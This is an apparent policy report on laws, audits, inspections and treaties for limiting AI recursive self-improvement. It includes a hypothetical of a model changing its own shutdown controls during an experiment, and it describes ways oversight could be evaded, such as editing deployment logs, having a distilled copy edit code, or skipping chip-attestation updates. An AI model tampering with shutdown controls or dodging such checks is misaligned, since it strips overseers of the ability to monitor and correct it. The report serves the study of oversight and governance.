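Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March 2027, using 10^26 operations, and has not released it. The next day the model starts designing and running small experiments for its successor, and an engineer approves each result. The company plans to train the successor in June. Suppose also that each proposal becomes law on 1 March, while any new agency is still being set up.

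Under Sanders's bill, the experiments might be lawful. If each one trains a test model with 10^22 operations, the company could run a thousand of them and use 10^25 operations in total without training any system large enough to fall under the pause. But the bill also forbids deploying an unreleased system, so the experiments would be unlawful if deployment includes use inside the company. The June training run would be a clear breach even with the engineer's approval, and whoever recklessly went ahead with it could face prison.

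Under Khanna's bill, whether the ban applies could depend on human approval. People are still directing the training, so the experiments would probably not count as the self-improvement he wants to ban. The company would need a licence for the June run. But if the model changed its own shutdown controls during an experiment, the ban would apply even if the engineer had approved the result without noticing the change.

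On the wider reading, Amodei's law would delay the experiments until at least 30 April, or 30 May if the wait were 90 days. The company could use its previous model in the meantime. On the narrower reading, the company could start at once because an engineer approves each result. The law would then do nothing about people who approve work they don't understand.

| | Experiments from 2 March | Training the successor in June |
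|---|---|---|
| Laws of the EU, California and New York | Lawful | Lawful |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Unclear; depends on whether internal use is deployment | Unlawful during the pause; criminal if reckless |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Probably lawful | Lawful only with a licence |
| Amodei's proposal | Delayed 60 to 90 days; lawful at once on the narrower reading | Lawful after the required risk assessment, if the company meets the safety thresholds |

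### Whether prison would change what researchers do

Fines may do little to deter the largest companies. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a dangerous model. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* puts the maximum penalty at $20 million per violation, which is 0.002% of the value of a $1 trillion company.

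An employer can pay an employee's fine but can't serve their prison sentence. Personal liability also gives an engineer a simple reason to refuse an order. It removes the excuse that someone else would have done the work anyway, because that person would be at risk too. Britain's prison term for breaking the 14-day limit on embryo research is poor evidence that such threats work, because nobody could have broken the limit for most of the time since 1990.

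The threat is weaker if the offence is hard to prove. After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain made it a crime for a senior banker to cause a bank's failure through a reckless decision, punishable by up to seven years in prison. No one is known to have been prosecuted for it. Proving recklessness in AI research might be even harder. Experts disagree about how dangerous a given step is, so a researcher could mistakenly believe that a training run was safe without being reckless.

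There is little direct evidence on how such a law would affect recruitment. It would probably deter cautious people most, because they take the risk of prison seriously. They are also the people a laboratory most needs when it approves a training run. Those who remained might be more confident that nothing would go wrong. Companies would probably offer higher pay for jobs that carried a risk of prosecution, as they do for other unpleasant work.

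One remedy is to make only a few people liable. Since 2002 the chief executive and chief financial officer of an American public company have had to certify its financial reports, and either can go to prison for up to 20 years for wilfully certifying a false one. A frontier developer could likewise name one executive who authorises each large training run. Most engineers could then do ordinary research without worrying about prosecution, though a manager might still press them to hide problems from that executive.

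A stronger objection is that the threat of prison could discourage disclosure. In 1977 Axel Ullrich's superiors did not mention his breach of the DNA guidelines when they announced his result, even though nobody faced prison for it. A team that risked 20 years in prison would have much more reason to keep quiet. In the United States, employees who might face prosecution can also refuse to answer investigators' questions. Because recklessness depends on what a person knew, researchers might avoid learning whether an experiment was dangerous.

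For decades, American pilots have usually been able to avoid a fine or licence suspension by reporting an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime. An AI law could treat prompt reporting the same way and reserve prison for people who knowingly authorise a forbidden run or conceal one. Khanna's penalty for disabling logs partly follows this approach, because it punishes an act that would stop others from finding out what happened.

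Researchers could also take forbidden work abroad, as Martin Cline did in 1980. But an AI researcher needs a large data centre, which a company can't move abroad quickly. A law that also made data-centre operators responsible could stop researchers abroad from using American chips for forbidden work. It would not stop someone from joining a foreign company with enough chips of its own, so relocation is a bigger danger if the law also drives away people who do lawful research.

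The case for personal liability is strongest when it applies to a few informed people and a specific act. Threatening prison for anyone who recklessly breaches a broad ban would probably frighten more people, but it might also leave regulators with less information.

### Objections to the proposals

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that the regulator is the weak point in Amodei's plan. He says Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Large companies could afford lawyers to shape the rules and keep newcomers out.

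From the opposite side, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear that companies would continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". They don't think scientists or regulators can reliably tell what a model may later be able to do. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes both their essay and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who accuses Anthropic of inconsistency. Bullock says the only federal bill the company had supported was an industry draft of October 2026. It would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent.

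In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that governments should have the power to stop or discourage the release of models that carry a serious risk of catastrophe. Amodei now says promoting his five principles will be one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing a strong bill based on the essay and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

The risk of regulatory capture depends partly on how much officials have to decide. They must decide each licence application, and a company with good lawyers can influence the decision. A fixed wait of 90 days leaves them little to decide, and it affects only companies that train frontier models, so a small competitor would have no new paperwork. Amodei's version would lose some of this advantage if the agency had wide discretion to extend the wait or exempt particular work.

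Opponents also warn that China would benefit. Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'* quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, predicting that "China will overlap us" if American governments regulate AI. How soon that might happen depends on how much each new model speeds up research. If a model makes researchers 20% faster, a 90-day wait for it sets them back 15 days. With two new models a year, they would lose a month a year, so a six-month lead over Chinese companies that otherwise kept pace would last about six years.

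If each new model doubled the speed of research, however, a 90-day wait would set research back 45 days. At three models a year, these delays would erase the lead in about sixteen months. The objection is therefore weak while AI helps research only modestly, but strong during the rapid self-improvement that the law is meant to slow.

Supporters answer that other countries should adopt the same limit. Sanders's bill would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and Khanna wants a treaty with China that bans self-improving AI. He argues that Chinese leaders have even more reason than Americans to fear losing control of it, because they run a much more closed society. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead suggests that it may be good to start with domestic rules, although its researchers had earlier put an international agreement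 first.

Vague definitions are especially a problem in criminal law, because American courts can strike down an offence that ordinary people can't understand. Experts could argue for years about whether an AI surpasses people in "most fields". The ban on systems able to deceive people is too broad, because models on sale in 2026 could already do that. The pause is clearer, since it relies on a number that developers can calculate. The new department would also write detailed rules, but officials would then decide much of what could send a researcher to prison.

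Some people who share Sanders's concern think his bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks Amodei's plan doesn't go far enough. He told TechCrunch that its waiting periods were "too fast" and that nothing in it would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

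### Congress after the elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will control them from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Yassamin Ansari, an original House supporter of the Casar bill, wants her party to put a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda "on day 1".

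Opponents of a ban still have the numerical advantage in Congress. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for a ban, 31 more representatives and 11 more senators would have to join them.

Trump could well veto such a law. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, so he would have to reverse himself to accept Khanna's licences or the approvals in Sanders's bill. In September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. But according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, he has favoured kill switches, so he may be more open to a law on emergencies than to one on the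 pace of research. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, also expects a potentially chilly response from the White House.

Both parties are divided over regulation. In *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026), Daniel Castro describes two possible alliances, one of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to limit the pace of AI development, and another of pragmatists in both parties who want to strengthen American leadership and speed up adoption.

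Bills to gather information have better prospects. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Democrat George Whitesides and Republican Pat Harrigan support, would have a federal centre track AI self-improvement without limiting it. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to the July letter from AI company employees. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was reworking her FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the changes by the start of December.

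Congress also divides AI legislation among committees. Even the two versions of the superintelligence ban went to committees with different subjects, Oversight in the House and Commerce in the Senate. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, proposes a single committee of both chambers to deal with the danger from automated AI research. Such a committee could build expertise and question companies in one place, but both chambers would still have to pass whatever it recommended.

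Two Democratic senators, Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján, had asked in September for a Senate-only select committee. Luján's committee would hold hearings and develop policy but leave existing committees their powers (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a new panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled one out in October. Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee, lost the Senate Democratic leadership contest on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who had not taken a position.

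States may act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments in November. The House draft of June 2026 would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop frontier models. Trahan's new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal law, so California could still impose its own waiting period.

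## How a limit could be checked and agreed between countries

A limit in one country would leave companies elsewhere free to carry on, so governments would want to know that foreign companies were holding back before restraining their own. In a stag hunt, both sides will keep to a limit if they trust each other, but in the earlier example each company had to be more than two-thirds sure that the other would keep to it. Verification, meaning checks by outsiders, could give them that confidence. In 2026 much of the equipment for it did not exist. The employees who signed the July letter wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

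### What an inspector could see

If a laboratory attempted full recursive self-improvement despite a limit forbidding it, large-scale computing would be the hardest thing to hide, because training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips and can't be passed off as a small experiment. An inspector could read electricity meters, count chips and examine the records of which jobs ran on them.

The research that precedes a large training run is much harder to detect than the run itself. Eight modern chips running for a day perform about 7 × 10^20 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the 10^25 at which the EU presumes systemic risk. An AI could test many new training methods at that scale. An inspector who watched only for large runs would see the run that finally used the best method, but would not learn that an AI had devised it.

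Logs of internal deployment are the most direct evidence of whether a company kept to a waiting period. If a model finished training on 30 November and the logs show it editing its successor's training code on 5 December, the company broke a 14-day wait. But the logs can't be used to determine which work counts as exempt safety research. They also might not reveal the use of a copy, since engineers could train a smaller model to imitate the new one and have the smaller one edit the code. And the logs are of little use if the agents or their managers can edit them.

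Code repositories record who submitted each change, so an inspector could track the share of changes that came from AI. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI use in 17% of code submissions to open-source AI projects by mid-2026. They treat this as a minimum, because an engineer who uses AI on a private machine may leave no trace. A company's own systems would give a better count, but the count wouldn't show which changes mattered.

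In interviews, staff can describe intentions and projects that don't appear in any log. Inspectors who interview people separately can also check their accounts for contradictions. Interviews will miss whatever the company has kept from its employees, and people who fear for their jobs may say little.

Outsiders can follow the pace of a company's new models without its help. A sudden run of much better models would be a reason to inspect. But this evidence appears only after the self-improvement loop has run, and money or luck could also explain the improvement. A company can also hide the pace by withholding its best models. Anthropic held Mythos back for safety reasons, and another company could do the same to hide its progress.

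None of these checks is reliable alone, but a company that cheated would have to get past all of them. If each of the five had a 30% chance of exposing a breach and they failed independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 83%. Suppose a rival government starts out 60% sure that the company is complying. If all five checks found nothing, its confidence would rise to about 90%, well above the two-thirds in the earlier example. But if the checks succeed or fail together, because one manager can falsify all the evidence, they would catch a breach only 30% of the time, and finding nothing would raise confidence to just 68%. So it matters a great deal that the evidence comes from people and equipment that no single manager controls.

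### Comprehension audits

Even if all this evidence is in order, the people who approved each step may not have understood what they were approving. Bodkin and colleagues proposed the comprehension audit in October 2026 to test that understanding. Their study of open-source projects gives some reason to worry. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of its earlier level for submissions with no visible AI use, and to 36% for those with it. Fewer comments don't prove that reviewers understood less, and companies may differ from open-source projects, but reviewers were giving each line less attention.

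An audit covers one contribution, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how a model is trained. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results must answer for all of it, even if hundreds of agents did it. They need to thoroughly understand the design, how the important code behaves, and why they made their decisions. They need only good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results. They don't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can do that yet.

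The auditors should know the subject as well as the researchers do. They choose some contributions at random and others because something looks wrong, such as a large change that hardly anyone reviewed. They study the documents and code without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to cram. The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles the oral defence of a doctoral thesis. Researchers may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse anything or compose answers. At least one person has to answer each important question. The auditors judge what the researchers understood when they approved the work, so researchers must say if they learned something afterwards.

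A single critical gap counts as a failure. The team must then stop developing the contribution, and the company may not release any system that depends on it, or use one internally, until the auditors confirm that people understand it. After repeated failures, the company must also withdraw affected releases. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place while the board decides. The work also goes on hold if the team keeps postponing the meeting. Individuals are not to be penalized for a failure, since people who expected punishment would hide what they didn't know.

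The audits are better at detecting a general decline in compliance than a single violation. If 25% of a laboratory's contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17). If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. But if a laboratory completes 200 contributions in three months, 17 random audits have only an 8.5% chance of including any particular one.

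Nobody had tried the method at a frontier developer when Bodkin and colleagues described it, and they admit that the grading needs practice. The method would miss a secret project, although they think a large one would be hard to hide because companies track who uses their chips. The audits also don't cover people outside the companies, and open-source projects have already run research loops in which no person reviewed the intermediate work.

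A less obvious weakness is that a team could pass the audit by explaining every part of the training code even if nobody could say what goals the resulting model had, because the researchers are excused from knowing that. The audit would catch someone who approves each step without reading it, which most of the other proposed checks would miss, but it would not show that the steps were safe.

### Evaluators inside the company

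Auditors could do this work with the employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators in September 2026, but not on a short visit. An evaluator who worked in the building could get an alert before each large training run, see how the company divides its chips between projects, and ask an engineer why a job had been running all weekend. An evaluator there all year might notice a sudden acceleration within days.

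Published standards for such work vary in how much they require. Bodkin and colleagues describe AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. It doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who build the system, so an evaluator could meet the standard and learn almost nothing about self-improvement. A 2026 scheme by Brundage and colleagues has four levels of assurance. From the second level up, auditors get deep access for months and can interview staff.

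Access is of limited use if the evaluator depends on the company's goodwill. Even METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, can't assess a laboratory that won't let it in, and Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish. Bodkin and colleagues consider compulsory audits a strong remedy if the company can't choose its auditor. They also want an outside body to keep certifying the auditors, and the people doing the audits to change from time to time. Few organisations have the necessary expertise, and each has only a handful of laboratories to work with, so an evaluator that offends one can lose a large part of its work.

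Evaluators also need to be free to report what they find. A contract could let them report a breach directly to a regulator, without first letting the company delete parts of the report. The company could still fairly want to keep its training methods secret from competitors, but the regulator can receive the full report and publish a version that leaves them out.

Checking a limit is harder between countries. A Chinese official would have little reason to trust an American evaluator, and an American company would probably not let a Chinese inspector read its training code. Governments could agree on a few questions that the evaluator may answer, such as whether a model worked on its successor before the waiting period ended. The other side would then learn whether the company had complied but not how it trains its models. Both governments would still have to trust the evaluator, so they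 might prefer one from a third country.

### Checks built into the chips

Equipment could replace some of that trust. A tamper-resistant part of each chip would record what kind of work the chip had done and sign the record with a secret key. An inspector in another country could then check that nobody had altered the record. This is called remote attestation. It was not ready for a treaty in 2026, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe it as at an early stage in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They expect that owners could evade it if inspectors didn't know where the chips were, for example by never installing the update that turns the checks on. In September Brakel was still asking governments to put more money into hardware verification so that it could support a future agreement between the United States and China.

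Such equipment first has to distinguish training from inference, the running of a finished model. That distinction would be most of what inspectors need to check a cap on training. It is much less useful for checking a limit on self-improvement, because the agents that do research on the next model are themselves finished models. A thousand agents writing training code and a thousand answering customers' letters could look much the same in a chip's records. An inspector would have to know what the agents were writing, which raises the problem of trade secrets again.

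### What governments and campaigners asked for

The most ambitious demands came from people who had no power to meet them. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit AI uses and behaviours too dangerous to permit anywhere, and to enforce the prohibitions. They cited the agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported that senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed, but said the signatories would probably struggle to turn the call into action.

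A year later, on 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that countries which host or supply AI companies should set clear boundaries together, according to WAM's *UN calls on countries hosting AI technologies, supply chains to work together* (2026). He also asked for independent verification. A week later he sent an open letter to governments and companies, though he can't order either to act. Brakel cites the letter as urging countries to press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. The UN's own news report, carried by Global Issues as *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’: Türk* (2026), doesn't mention self-improvement. It describes requests for incident reports, checks of what AI systems can do, and closer alignment between American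 and Chinese rules.

The leaders who met in New York that month asked for less. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched their appeal on 21 September with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) says that AI must stay under human direction, oversight and control. It calls on companies to accept compulsory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when an AI system crosses a capability threshold.

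The leaders mentioned neither recursive self-improvement nor a pause. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that their organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown, and that Stubb would personally like a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Testing before deployment would come too late for a model that had already helped to build its successor inside the company. A threshold for automated research could lead to a meeting of governments, but the text doesn't require anyone to stop while they meet.

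A day after the launch, the list of supporters had grown to 21 countries and the Commission, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), and other leaders could still join. But *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the original list. The first two are home to most of the major AI companies. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the appeal and backed exploring the new institution, according to *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (WAM, 2026).

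On 24 September three civil-society groups, AI Safety Connect, CeSIA and The Future Society, called for a limit on recursive self-improvement, which the leaders had left out. The heading of their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges "limiting recursive self-improvement" as countries come together on AI. Another group of more than 60 organisations and experts called for a global moratorium on all frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Such a moratorium would stop much ordinary AI development along with self-improvement.

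The United States and China dealt with the matter separately. On 25 September, after Trump and Xi met, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called simply an AI dialogue. The dialogue's next exchange was due by November. The channel could be useful because a government that hears quickly about a rival's accident is less likely to mistake it for an attack. But neither government would learn from it whether the other's companies were letting AI design its successors.

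By early December 2026, there was no known binding international limit on recursive self-improvement, and the deadline in the Global Call was weeks away. The leaders' appeal was not binding either, and it left governments to negotiate the thresholds. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is due to hold its second session in New York in May 2027, according to UN India's *From AI to 'killer robots'*.

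### One treaty in detail

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe a much stricter agreement in a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Their treaty would stop AI from becoming generally more capable, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing systems. It therefore covers far more than full RSI. They want the halt to begin before anyone builds an AI that could automate AI research.

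The United States and China would lead the agreement, because a halt by one of them would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody else did, another country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The two would be the first members of an executive council and could add others. States that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and those that refused could face sanctions.

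The main rule caps the computing used to train a model. The last column of the table shows how long each size of training run would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, if each chip performed a rather optimistic 10^15 useful operations a second.

| Operations used in training | Rule under the treaty | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
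| Above 10^24 | Forbidden | More than two years |

The cap is a tenth of the level at which Sanders's bill would pause development. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would ban training another model with that much computation.

Sixteen chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, are also the most that anyone would be allowed to keep together outside a monitored facility. To find the rest, governments would follow sales records, require owners to report their chips, watch for unusual electricity use and inspect sites at short notice. Scher and colleagues don't think tracking new chips is enough, even though these will soon outnumber the old ones, because a secret project needs only a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's supply that is. Until reliable hardware checks exist, inspectors would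 need continuing physical access.

A cap on computing would not last without a restriction on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 a little over four years from now, and someone could train it without approval on 16 chips. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth nearly two years of ordinary progress.

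The treaty would therefore forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable and research that would help people defeat the inspections. It would allow specialised work, such as software for self-driving cars. Governments might later extend the ban to other approaches to AI if these seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but say they see no alternative here.

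Checking for forbidden research would depend mostly on people. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. As a technical check, a laboratory that trained a medium-sized model would be allowed to use only methods from an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. This could work well against a laboratory that used its discovery openly, but it would miss one that waited to use its discovery until it left the treaty.

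The members would respond to open violations with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could then disrupt the work in other ways. Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions against states that broke arms-control agreements, so they don't exclude force. The restrictions could end once researchers had controlled AI successfully for years and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

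Scher and colleagues say the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and they suggest starting with transparency and other small steps. But by their own argument, waiting could make a treaty harder to verify. Once someone has trained an AI that can do much of AI research, they write, a treaty would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would take more invasive inspections. Given how much of Anthropic's research Claude was leading by August 2026, a treaty designed in 2025 to prevent such systems may already need the extra controls.

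### Whether policing research needs too much surveillance

Some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues thought that enforcing red lines would require authoritarian control. The treaty gives them reason to worry, because officials would register the owners of large computers, question scientists about their ideas and decide which ideas were forbidden. A government that wanted to silence an inconvenient researcher could use secret evidence to accuse them of working on a forbidden algorithm.

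Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers but think the present course is more dangerous. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in the world, with little to stop them from keeping power permanently. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts publication of nuclear research. They suggest defining the new powers narrowly, sharing control of them among several countries and making their use transparent.

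The state already has such powers, but that doesn't show it should have more. Nuclear research needs rare materials, whereas anyone with a laptop can try a small idea in machine learning. The comparison with a company that controls a superintelligence persuades only people who think superintelligence might arrive soon. Someone who expects slow progress would see decades of monitoring in exchange for protection against a remote danger.

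Scher and colleagues' better argument is that restricting research now could prevent more surveillance later. If training methods keep improving, ordinary home computers will eventually be able to train dangerous models, and a government that wanted to stop this would have to monitor everyone's computer. They think that would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. Restricting perhaps 20,000 specialists is a smaller intrusion. A hundred inspectors could interview all of them once a year by doing 200 interviews each. But if the methods improve in secret anyway, people will have lost some freedom and will still have to choose between mass surveillance and letting dangerous models be trained.

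A limit on full RSI alone would require much less monitoring. Inspectors would work mainly at the few companies with enough chips to turn a new method into a frontier model, where staff already use machines that record what they do. Nobody would have to monitor private computers or forbid a student's experiment. Someone might still discover a better training method at home with an AI's help, and inspectors would learn of it only when a laboratory used it.
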